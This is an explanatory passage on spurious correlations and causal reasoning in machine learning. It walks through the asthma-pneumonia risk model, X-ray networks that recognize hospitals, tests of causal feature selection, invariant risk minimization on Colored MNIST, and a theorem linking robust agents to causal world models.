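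None of the simple corrections recovers the right risk. Without the asthma feature, a model trained on the invented records would give everyone a risk of 9.1%, although asthmatics in ordinary care have a risk of 20%. In the real data, features such as wheezing could also partly stand in for asthma. Training only on patients without asthma would give asthmatics a risk of 9.4%. Relabeling every asthmatic in the data as having died would get asthmatics admitted, but Caruana and colleagues point out that it confuses care with death.

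Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. Doctors can inspect each curve and redraw it. The model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had flagged in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care, and would edit the curves if further investigation confirmed it.

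A readable model makes it easier to ask such questions, but only people who know how hospitals work can answer them. The usual test of accuracy does not help, because the patients in the test set received the same kind of care as those in the training set. A model with a corrected asthma curve would probably score slightly worse on that test.

### How a network can recognize a hospital

With chest X-rays, a model can be misled by features that have no effect on the patient at all. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from American hospital systems. They had 158,323 images:

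| | X-rays | Labeled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images scored an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test.

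The pneumonia rates explain how the hospital could be so informative. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with pneumonia is ranked above a random patient without it. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other images came from NIH, so the hospital alone ranks about 73% of these pairs correctly. In another 25%, both patients come from the same hospital, and guessing ranks half of those pairs correctly. Ranking by hospital alone therefore gives an AUC of 0.73 + 0.25/2, or about 0.86.

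When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, it scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients. Its score in Indiana was therefore no worse than its score at either hospital it was trained on. The score of 0.931 had mostly overstated how well the network could distinguish sick patients from healthy ones in the same hospital.

To find out whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues ran an experiment. They put together five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. Only the split between the hospitals varied:

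| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of pneumonia in the training data, the network did better at the training hospitals and worse in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the confidence intervals for the best and worst scores overlap. But all four networks trained on unequal splits did worse in Indiana than the one trained on the equal split. Since the researchers set the split themselves, this is good evidence that the correlation between hospital and pneumonia changed what the networks learned.

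Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heatmaps showed that it responded strongly to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have prevented the network from identifying the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty. Differences in equipment or in how hospitals process and compress images may be responsible.

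Training a model for a single hospital might not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and 41.1% of the ward patients had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of the emergency patients.

The simplest graph for all this is:

- token ← hospital → pneumonia label

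The arrow from hospital to label partly reflects record-keeping. The software that labeled Mount Sinai's images counted a case as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospitals used. The hospitals also had different patients. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. This suggests a second graph, in which a patient's condition affects both where the X-ray is taken and whether it shows pneumonia. Zech and colleagues could not determine how much each explanation contributed. In both graphs the token's correlation with pneumonia is spurious, since moving the token would not change anyone's lungs or diagnosis.

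### Tides, moonlight and chest tubes

A model should not rely on the token, but it can use effects of the outcome as well as causes. The cloudy patches that radiologists look for in an X-ray are effects of pneumonia, and a network restricted to causes of pneumonia would have to ignore them.

Some effects of a disease are still poor features, as prescriptions were for finding undiagnosed heart disease. Zech and colleagues mention a similar problem with pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network can learn to find the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. The correlation is causal and should hold in any hospital that uses chest tubes, but the network can miss patients in the emergency department who have not had a tube inserted yet.

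Spurious correlations can also be both stable and useful. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight:

- tidal range ← phase of the moon → moonlight

Someone who could measure only the brightness of the night sky could predict the tides fairly well, even though neither causes the other and lighting up a harbor would not move the water. The relationship is not linear, because the tidal range is large at both full moon and new moon, but it has lasted far longer than any hospital's choice of scanner. The prediction would fail on cloudy nights, when the brightness no longer shows the phase of the moon.

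The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues assigns a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Doctors probably skip the test when a patient looks healthy, so a missing result reflects some of their judgment and helps predict risk, even though skipping the test doesn't protect the patient. It would stop being useful if the hospital started testing everyone.

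As with running and heart disease, a correlation can therefore be causal but unsuitable for a task, like the ones involving asthma and chest tubes, or spurious but useful, like the one involving moonlight.

### Four other standards for calling a correlation spurious

Most machine-learning researchers who write about spurious correlations do not define them by causation. Bell and Wang searched for papers that mentioned spurious correlations, spurious features or "shortcuts" and kept 287 relevant ones. They read 65 closely to identify the standards researchers used to judge a correlation, then classified the other 222 by the same standards. A paper could fall under more than one standard.

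| A model should use correlations that ... | Papers |
|---|---|
| hold for unseen data (generalizability) | 126 (44%) |
| are relevant to the task (relevance) | 104 (36%) |
| do no social or ethical harm (harmfulness) | 80 (28%) |
| a human would use for the same task (human-likeness) | 53 (18%) |
| are causal | 12 (4%) |

Bell and Wang use the X-ray study to show that where the fault lies depends on which of the four non-causal standards is applied. They write as if the pneumonia network had been found to detect the metal token, but the heatmaps came from the network that identified which hospital an X-ray came from. The experiment with unequal pneumonia rates is better evidence that the pneumonia networks used information about the hospital in some way.

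The hospital marker fails the standard of generalizability in Indiana but meets it on new patients from Mount Sinai and NIH, whose data were also unseen. Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely specify where they expect a correlation to hold, and no useful correlation holds under every conceivable change. If only these two hospitals ever used the network, and nothing about them changed, this standard would give no reason to object to the network's use of the marker.

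The marker seems irrelevant if the task is to find signs of pneumonia in an image, since a piece of metal has nothing to do with the lungs. But if the task were to estimate how likely a patient is to have pneumonia, the hospital, which the marker identifies, would be relevant, because patients at Mount Sinai were more likely to be labeled as having it. Developers could then give the model the hospital's name openly, so that users at a new hospital would know to replace it with their own pneumonia rate.

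A radiologist would not diagnose pneumonia from a token, so the marker also fails the test of human-likeness. But radiologists do consider whether a patient comes from intensive care or a routine checkup, which is similar information. The test could also exclude signs of disease too faint for any radiologist to see, and finding those is one reason to build such a network.

The harm depends on how the hospital uses the predictions. Zech and colleagues set the threshold for each test so that the network would catch 95% of pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, the network falsely flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia in the combined test and 77% in Indiana. A hospital that expected the 29% rate would be unprepared for the extra work. If it instead used a threshold from another hospital, it might miss patients with pneumonia.

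The asthma rule is different, because asthma is relevant to pneumonia and the rule should generalize to any hospital that sends asthmatics to intensive care. A doctor would also consider asthma, but as a reason to admit the patient. The clearest objection to the rule is that it would harm asthmatics, which one can see only by asking what would happen if their care changed. A causal graph helps answer that question even when the correlation it explains is not spurious.

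### Whether causal features do better in new places

Many researchers have hoped that causal features would be the safer choice for a model that has to work somewhere new. The argument assumes that the direct causes of an outcome produce it in the same way everywhere, so the distribution of the outcome given those causes stays the same however much the other variables change. If all of the direct causes are available as features, a model that uses only them has the smallest possible worst-case error across arbitrarily large interventions on the features.

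Nastl and Hardt tested this hope on 16 tasks that used tables of data about people to predict outcomes such as whether someone has diabetes, is unemployed or voted. Each task divided naturally into familiar and new settings. For income, they trained models on data from other parts of the United States and tested them on data from New England. For unemployment, the new setting was people without a high school diploma.

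They sorted the features of each task with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. For diabetes, the 25 features included:

- 4 causal features, such as sex and education, which almost certainly affect diabetes and which diabetes is unlikely to affect
- 13 more that were arguably causal, such as obesity and diet, which may affect diabetes but which diabetes may also affect
- 6 effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure and heart disease

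Nastl and Hardt then trained about 42,000 models of many types, using only the causal features, the causal and arguably causal features, or all features. In every task, the models with all features were the most accurate in both familiar and new settings, allowing for statistical error. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy as those with all features when moved to a new setting. The one apparent exception was hospital mortality, where the causal model's accuracy held up because it predicted the more common outcome for everybody.

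In all five tasks where effects of the outcome were available as features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new settings. Methods that look for invariant features, whose relation to the outcome stays the same across settings, did no better than ordinary models with the causal and arguably causal features. The PC algorithm found direct causes in only 4 of the 14 tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. One of its supposed causes of unemployment was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly an effect.

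The strict causal selections were often very small, which makes the comparison uneven. For hospital mortality, the causal models had 5 features and the full models had 7,491. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. The broader selection is a fairer test. In 15 of the 16 tasks, it lost about as much accuracy in new settings as the full set did, so discarding features gave no clear protection against that loss.

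Nastl and Hardt also checked whether misclassifying a few features could explain the result. They moved single features in and out of the causal sets and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. All of these subsets left out the skill that the question tested, which is an obvious cause of the answer.

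### Replies to the test

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory but doubt that its assumptions hold for data like these, and the main replies largely agree. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) looked at three of the tasks in which the causal models had fallen furthest behind. Many features labeled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between settings. For many non-causal features, that relation hardly changed, so a model could safely use them.

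Machlanski and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels were wrong or that there were unmeasured common causes. Another possibility is that causes have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved results much more in Tennessee than in California. Either way, someone who selects features by expert judgment today would face the same difficulty.

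The reply also includes a simulation in which causal features win. Its simplest version has one causal feature x and one other feature r, which are independent and have variance 1:

y = x + s·r + noise

The noise also has variance 1, and s is 1 in the training data. A model with both features learns to predict x + r, while a model with only the causal feature predicts x. In a new setting with a different s, their average squared errors are:

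- both features: (1 − s)² + 1
- causal feature only: s² + 1

If nothing changes, the model that uses r has an error of 1 and the causal model has an error of 2, so using r helps. If the relation reverses and s becomes −1, the errors are 5 and 2. The two models are equally good at s = 0.5, so r has to lose more than half of its predictive strength before leaving it out reduces the error. The formula treats r as a cause of y, but the comparison depends only on how s changes. This result fits the theory, since the causal model has the smaller worst-case error and a new setting need not be close to the worst case.

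In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute the result to hidden common causes that vary between settings. Suppose a model predicts income from education, and local wage levels affect both. A model trained in low-wage states will underestimate incomes in a high-wage state. Adding people's rent would help because rent reflects local wages, even though raising someone's rent does not raise their income. Rent would stop helping in a state that introduced strict rent control. Reddy and colleagues prove that when hidden common causes vary between settings, relations that stay the same everywhere are not enough for the best predictions. A model also has to learn what is particular to each setting, and non-causal features can supply that information.

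Later results are mostly consistent with keeping the extra features. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained models on patients admitted before 2014 and tested them on later ones. A model restricted to direct causes predicted well, but one with all the variables did better. *CAFE* (2026) uses causal structure only as a loose guide for building new features from existing ones. Its models kept 91% to 95% of their performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A correlation-based method did worse than the unprocessed features in two of these three moves. Causal knowledge may therefore help in constructing features, even if it is a poor reason to discard them.

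All these tests measure how well a model predicts outcomes that people's existing practices helped produce. The asthma rule could pass such a test in every hospital that gives asthmatics intensive care, and the danger would appear only once doctors acted on the rule. Nastl and Hardt themselves say that causal methods may prove useful for predicting the risk of dying from pneumonia outside the hospital.

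## Coloured digits and learning from several environments

Nastl and Hardt used published research and expert judgment to decide which features were causes. Researchers can also learn this partly from data by comparing several environments, which are settings, such as hospitals or time periods, where some correlations may differ. A feature may be a cause if its relation to the outcome stays the same across hospitals. If the relation changes, a model that relies on the feature may do badly at a new hospital.

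### Why direct causes give stable predictions

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen explain in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) that intervening on variables other than the outcome does not change how the outcome depends on its full set of direct causes. How it depends on its effects, its indirect causes, or only some of its direct causes may change.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example with a cause x₁, an outcome y and an effect x₂:

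- x₁ varies randomly with variance σ²
- y = x₁ + noise with variance σ²
- x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

If σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, the best linear predictions of y are:

| Features used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | 0.95x₂ | 0.98x₂ |
| Both | 0.09x₁ + 0.91x₂ | 0.05x₁ + 0.95x₂ |

Only the prediction from the cause is the same in both environments, but it is much less accurate in them than the prediction from both features. In the first environment, its average squared error is 10, compared with about 0.9. But if someone set x₂ to a million, the prediction from both features would jump to about 900,000, although y would not change.

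Peters and colleagues use this property to search for causes. Their method tests whether each possible set of features has the same relation to the outcome in all environments. It then keeps only the features that appear in every set that passes. The full set of direct causes should pass, so any feature the method keeps is very likely to be a direct cause.

Experiments that switched off individual yeast genes illustrate the test. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in these experiments than in ordinary cells, so the empty set of features fails the test. Among cells with similar activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. YPL273W is therefore a candidate direct cause of YMR321C's activity, although a larger sample might still reveal a difference.

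Unlike the PC algorithm, this method does not assume faithfulness. It also identifies no features as causes when the data cannot support a causal claim. For example, if all the environments are identical, even the empty set passes, so no feature belongs to every passing set.

The method assumes that the environments do not act directly on the outcome. The chest X-rays violate this assumption, because Mount Sinai's software labeled an image as pneumonia on weaker evidence than the other hospitals required. The same cloudy patch could get different labels at different hospitals, so even a real sign of pneumonia could fail the test. The main results also assume that no hidden common cause affects both the outcome and the features.

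### Invariant risk minimization

Testing every set of features quickly becomes impractical, since 20 features already have about a million subsets. In images, the features also can't simply be the pixels, because a single pixel is hardly a cause of anything. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), in which a neural network learns its own features.

The network has two parts. One part, Φ, turns an image x into features, and the other, w, predicts the label from them. If R_e is the average error in environment e, IRM solves this problem:

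minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must be the best predictor from Φ(x) in every training environment

For the usual measures of error, the condition means that cases with the same features must have the same average outcome in every environment. In the example above, this rules out x₂. The condition is weaker than that of Peters and colleagues, who require the whole distribution of prediction errors to stay the same. Their method would reject even x₁ in that example, because the noise in y varies between environments.

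Checking the condition exactly would mean finding the best w in each environment for every Φ the network tries. A practical version, IRMv1, has the network output a single number and fixes w at 1. It then minimizes:

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ(dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²]

The derivative shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error in environment e. If it would, the network is penalised, and λ determines how heavily.

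Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear data, invariance across enough training environments extends to other environments. If there are d measured features and the representation keeps r independent combinations of them, the proof requires roughly d − r + d/r environments that differ in sufficiently many ways, or about 12 when d = 20 and r = 10. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks, so they ran an experiment with one.

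### The Colored MNIST test

MNIST is a standard collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped each label with probability 25%. Finally they colored the images, mostly red for label 1 and green for label 0 in the training data, and mostly the reverse in the test data:

| | Shape matches label | Color matches label |
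|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

In training, color predicts the label better than shape does, but its reliability varies. A network that minimizes its error on the pooled training data has every reason to use color, and the results show that it did:

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
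| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM was less accurate in training but far more accurate in the test, where it came close to the network trained without colour. The best possible accuracy from shape alone is 75%.

Arjovsky and colleagues call the correlation between color and label spurious because they use the word for correlations that they do not expect to hold in the future as they did in the past. But the causal graph here is:

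- shape → label → color

The label causes the colour, so the correlation between them is causal. Colour is an unintended feature because it is an unreliable effect of the label, as a chest tube is an unreliable effect of a collapsed lung.

The comparison also favored IRM because Arjovsky and colleagues chose its training settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, which real users would not have (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*). When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings at random, IRM still had a clearly lower test error than ordinary training. But a network chosen by its results in the training environments would have done worse in the test than always predicting a value halfway between the two labels.

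### Two processes behind the same pooled data

IRM requires knowing which environment each image came from. Many datasets do not record this, so researchers have tried to infer the environments from the images and labels. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show in *ZIN* that this cannot work in general.

They consider pooled data with these probabilities:

- shape and color both match the label: 0.6375
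- only shape matches: 0.1125
- only color matches: 0.2125
- neither matches: 0.0375

Two different processes produce this distribution, each with two environments that contribute half of the data:

- **Shape is invariant.** The label matches the shape with probability 0.75. The color then matches the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other.
- **Color is invariant.** The label matches the color with probability 0.85. The shape then matches the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other.

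When shape is invariant, color matches the label with an average probability of 0.85. When color is invariant, shape matches it with an average probability of 0.75. Both processes therefore give 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 for two matches, 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 for shape alone, 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 for color alone and 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 for neither. The processes differ only when we separate the environments:

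| | Pooled | Shape invariant, environments 1 and 2 | Color invariant, environments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 0.6375 | 0.600 and 0.675 | 0.680 and 0.595 |
| Only shape | 0.1125 | 0.150 and 0.075 | 0.120 and 0.105 |
| Only color | 0.2125 | 0.200 and 0.225 | 0.170 and 0.255 |
| Neither | 0.0375 | 0.050 and 0.025 | 0.030 and 0.045 |

The causal graphs are shape → label → colour and colour → label → shape. They are Markov equivalent, so no independence test on the pooled data can distinguish them. Here the probabilities are also the same under both graphs, so no other test on the pooled data can distinguish them either.

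Lin and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST from each process. In the test data, the feature that was not invariant matched the label only 10% of the time. The test accuracies were:

| | Shape invariant | Color invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Inferred environments (EIIL) | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Known environments (IRM) | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the invariant feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

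Ordinary training relied on colour whether shape or colour was the invariant feature, because colour was the better predictor in the pooled data. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) first trains an ordinary model, then uses it to divide the data into environments. This works well if the ordinary model relies on the unintended feature, as it did when shape was invariant. When colour was invariant, the ordinary model already relied on the right feature, and EIIL led the network away from it.

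No method could do well on both tests without information about the environments, because the pooled data don't show whether to rely on shape or colour. When shape is invariant, the two disagree in 70% of the test images, and shape is right in 96% of those. When colour is invariant, they disagree in 78% of the images, and colour is right in 98% of those.

### Why the problem is general

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the example to any pooled data from a process with invariant features X_v and unintended features X_s. It shows that another process, whose invariant features include at least one of the features in X_s, can always produce exactly the same distribution.

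When there is a single invariant feature, the proof exchanges the roles of X_v and X_s. Any joint distribution factors as:

P(x_s) P(y | x_s) P(x_v | y, x_s)

We can therefore draw the unintended features X_s first, then the label given those features, and finally the formerly invariant feature given everything else. Each step needs only some random noise. In this process X_s causes the label, and environments may differ in the last step as long as the differences average out. The proof exchanges only one invariant feature, even if there are several. The same factorization allowed the smoking graph to fit any data on smoking and cancer.

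The theorem does not rule out methods that succeed by making further assumptions. For example, we can reasonably assume that people read digits by their shape, and a method with that assumption built in would do well on the original Colored MNIST. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions, because a method's success on one benchmark may only show that its assumption suits that benchmark.

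### What environment labels add

Recording the environment adds a variable E to the graph:

- shape invariant: shape → label → color ← E
- color invariant: color → label → shape ← E

These graphs are no longer equivalent. When shape is invariant, the environment and the label are independent given shape but correlated given colour, because colour is a collider. When colour is invariant, they are independent given colour but correlated given shape. The environment therefore plays the same role as the price of cigarettes in the survey about smoking.

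The environment labels help only because the analyst assumes that the environment does not directly affect the digit label, so both graphs omit an arrow from E to the digit label. This assumption would have failed if the people labelling the second batch of digits had been more careless. Shape would then have predicted the digit label less well in that batch, and IRM might have rejected shape.

Lin and colleagues also offer a compromise for data without environment labels. Their method, ZIN, uses additional information such as the time or place of each observation to divide the data into environments. It looks for the division across which a network's features are least stable, while the network looks for features that remain stable. This works under two conditions:

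- Given the invariant features, the additional information does not help predict the label.
- For each unintended feature, some division based on the additional information changes that feature's relation to the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, their method needs both conditions. A variable that directly causes the label, or that the label causes, violates the first condition.

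One of their experiments trained models to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa, then tested them on data from Africa. Ordinary training gave 58.3% accuracy on the test data. ZIN reached 66.1% when it used location to form environments, but 62.5% when it used climate, which is itself informative about land cover. EIIL reached 64.8% without either, presumably because its assumption happened to suit these data.

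In another experiment, networks had to recognize smiles in photographs of celebrities, where the researchers had made smiling correlate with gender. In the worst test environment, networks trained the ordinary way were 47.6% accurate. ZIN did no better with one additional annotation, such as whether the person looked young, but reached 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% when the researchers gave it environments based on gender, but ZIN is meant for people who don't already know which feature causes trouble.

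### Predictors that pass the test without being invariant

Even with correct environment labels, IRMv1 can choose the wrong predictor. Kamath and colleagues changed the numbers in Colored MNIST so that shape matches the label 90% of the time, while color matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Their labels are −1 and +1, and a prediction closer to either end expresses more confidence. "Error" in this table means half the average squared error, and color matches the label only 10% of the time in the test:

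| | Confidence if shape and color agree | Confidence if they disagree | Training errors | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | about 0.3 |
| IRM, exact condition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three predictors follow shape when shape and colour disagree, so they are equally accurate. But colour affects the confidence of the IRMv1 predictor even more than that of the ordinarily trained one. In the test, the IRMv1 predictor is most confident when shape and colour agree, but it is right in only half of those cases.

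The penalty does not detect this because it measures only whether scaling all the predictions would help. In the first training environment, the average label is about 0.95 when both features point to +1, so the prediction of 0.96 is slightly too high. When shape points to +1 and colour to −1, the average label is about 0.38, so the prediction of 0.29 is too low. Scaling the predictions up would hurt in the first case and help in the second, and the effects cancel exactly.

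They also cancel in every other environment of this kind. For squared error, the derivative is zero when the average squared prediction equals the average of the prediction times the label. Both averages change linearly with the reliability of color, so a predictor that passes in two environments passes in all of them. More environments therefore cannot rule out this predictor. They could make another one look better on average, but only if color were much less reliable in training.

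In experiments with real networks and images, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test error in this case. The networks did not find the exact solutions the theory describes, which seems to have helped IRMv1 here.

Finite samples cause a different problem, because even shape will match the label slightly more often in one environment than another. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by changing the probabilities in three environments by at most 0.5 percentage points. Only a prediction of zero then satisfied the strict linear version of IRM. A moderate λ allows for such differences, but nobody had a principled way to choose its value.

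*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), by Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues, describes a failure in environments that barely overlap. As Kamath and colleagues summarize it, a network can memorize which kinds of inputs belong to the training environments and behave almost like an invariant predictor on them. Far from the training data, it does no better than a network trained in the ordinary way. Its IRMv1 score is still nearly optimal, so the failure can't be detected from the score.

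A predictor can be invariant but still a poor choice. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two invariant features that IRM cannot combine. One feature always gives an error of 0.47, while the other gives an error between about 0.455 and 0.50, depending on the environment. If the training data come only from environments where the second feature does better, IRM will select it, even though its worst-case error is larger. The difference is small, but the case shows that a stable relation to the outcome does not guarantee a stable error.

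### Environments that vary too little

Environment labels are useless if the unintended features behave the same way everywhere. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove this for a linear model with normally distributed noise:

- y = a combination of the invariant features + noise
- each unintended feature = μ_e y + noise

Here μ_e is how strongly the unintended feature is related to the outcome in environment e. If μ_e is the same in every environment, all the environments have identical distributions and every possible combination of features looks invariant, so even unlimited data would not identify the right one. In Colored MNIST, this would happen if colour matched the label 85% of the time in both training environments.

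A learner may need many environments when there are several unintended features. Zhou and colleagues show that, apart from rare coincidences, a learner can identify the invariant features if the unintended features vary in every direction across the environments. With 4 invariant and 16 unintended dimensions, this takes at least 17 environments. Fewer can be enough if the unintended features vary in a simpler way.

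Learning also takes less data when the unintended features' relation to the outcome varies more between environments. If γ measures this variation, the required sample size is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples the data required. This result holds under conditions that include variation in every direction. In simulations, increasing γ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of invariant features that a method found from 20% to 100%. Data from one very different hospital may therefore be more useful than data from several similar ones.

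Sometimes a few exceptions to the unintended correlation are enough to keep a network accurate. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, trained networks to predict a variable A from data that also reflected B, an effect of A. In part of the training data, they set B independently of A. When a straight line could separate the cases perfectly by A, networks lost no accuracy even if B was set independently in only 1% of the data. Those networks saw the two kinds of data in separate batches, but networks trained in the ordinary way also stayed accurate until the share of exceptions fell to about 1%.

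When the cases overlapped, no rule could predict A perfectly from its own feature, so networks needed more exceptions. Larger networks were then more likely to rely on B. This fits Colored MNIST, where shape predicts the label only 75% of the time and color can improve accuracy. If shape predicted every label, color would not improve accuracy.

### When finding the invariant features may take too long

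Even if the data determine the invariant features, finding them may take too much computation to be practical. Zhou and colleagues construct data in which an exhaustive search would succeed with a moderate sample, but any fast algorithm would have to solve a problem that they assume is hard. An algorithm is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

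Their assumption resembles a well-known conjecture about finding a hidden group in a random network. Each pair of points in the network has a 50% chance of being linked, except that every pair within the group is linked. The conjecture is that no fast algorithm can find the group if it is much smaller than the square root of the number of points.

Zhou and colleagues make a similar assumption about prediction. They suppose that in some data source, the outcome depends on one hidden combination of a few features, which exhaustive search can find but no fast algorithm can. The conjecture about networks motivates this assumption, but they do not claim that it follows directly from existing results based on the conjecture. The assumption also fails for some problems of this form, including some simple linear ones where one can find the relevant features by measuring each feature's correlation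 with the outcome.

The argument adds one unintended feature whose relation to the outcome differs between environments. An algorithm that found the invariant combination in these data would also solve the problem assumed to be hard. The argument needs only two environments.

This problem is hard because the analyst must find the hidden combination that predicts the outcome, which would be hard even without an unintended feature. The unintended feature is easy to detect because its correlation with the outcome changes between environments. The proof therefore shows that environment labels do not make every search easy, but it gives little reason to expect trouble with something as simple as colour. Zhou and colleagues describe their result as a worst case and list several conditions under which fast methods work, for example when the invariant and unintended features are uncorrelated within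 each environment.

### Whether a robust agent must have a causal model

IRM tries to make predictions robust without first drawing a causal graph. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that sufficient robustness still requires causal knowledge. An agent here is a system that makes decisions to achieve a goal. If an agent makes the best decision after every one of a large class of changes, someone could reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities from its decisions alone.

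The two processes for the coloured digits give a simple example. Suppose an agent has to guess a label without seeing the image, and scores a point if it is right. We tell it that, with probability q, we will paint the digit red before anyone assigns the label, and that otherwise we will set the label to 0.

If colour is invariant, a red digit gets the label 1 with probability 0.85. The overall probability of that label is 0.85q, so the agent should guess 1 once q exceeds 1/(2 × 0.85), or about 0.59. If shape is invariant, painting doesn't affect the label, so the overall probability is 0.5q and guessing 1 is never better than guessing 0. We can learn whether colour affects the label, and how strongly, by varying q and observing when the guess changes.

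The proof applies this method to all the variables that directly or indirectly affect the agent's score, including some that the agent may not observe. It has four main conditions:

- The agent does well after every "local" intervention on these variables and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that depends only on its own value, for example by fixing it or reversing it.
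- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.
- The agent's decision does not affect the other variables that determine its score. This is true of most prediction tasks but not of a robot that moves objects around.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so that the agent cannot simply make the same decision everywhere.

Telling the agent about the intervention makes its task easier, so an agent that succeeds without being told needs at least as much causal knowledge as one that is told.

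The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require finely tuned probabilities, as in the usual argument for faithfulness. For example, a variable might affect the outcome's spread but not its average, and so never change the best decision.

If an agent is imperfect, with an expected score at most δ below the best possible, the reconstructed probabilities are still approximately right, with an error proportional to δ when δ is small. Weak causal links may then be missing from the graph. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after such interventions.

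An agent that responds correctly to every intervention must know what interventions do, so one might object that the conclusion is contained in the premise. Richens and Everitt reply that the agent reveals only its decisions about one goal, yet these are enough to recover causal relations among variables it was never asked about. This is a real mathematical result, but its premise is very demanding, and a network that works in three hospitals does not come close to satisfying it. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would have learned a less complete model, but their theorems do not specify what that model would contain.

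The result shows that the agent's decisions, taken together, carry the same information as a causal model. It does not show that the agent contains anything resembling a graph, that it reasons about causes, or that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data do not determine the direction of an arrow, no training method can guarantee good decisions after all of these interventions. The pooled digits are an example, because the best guess after painting a digit red depends on which process produced the data.

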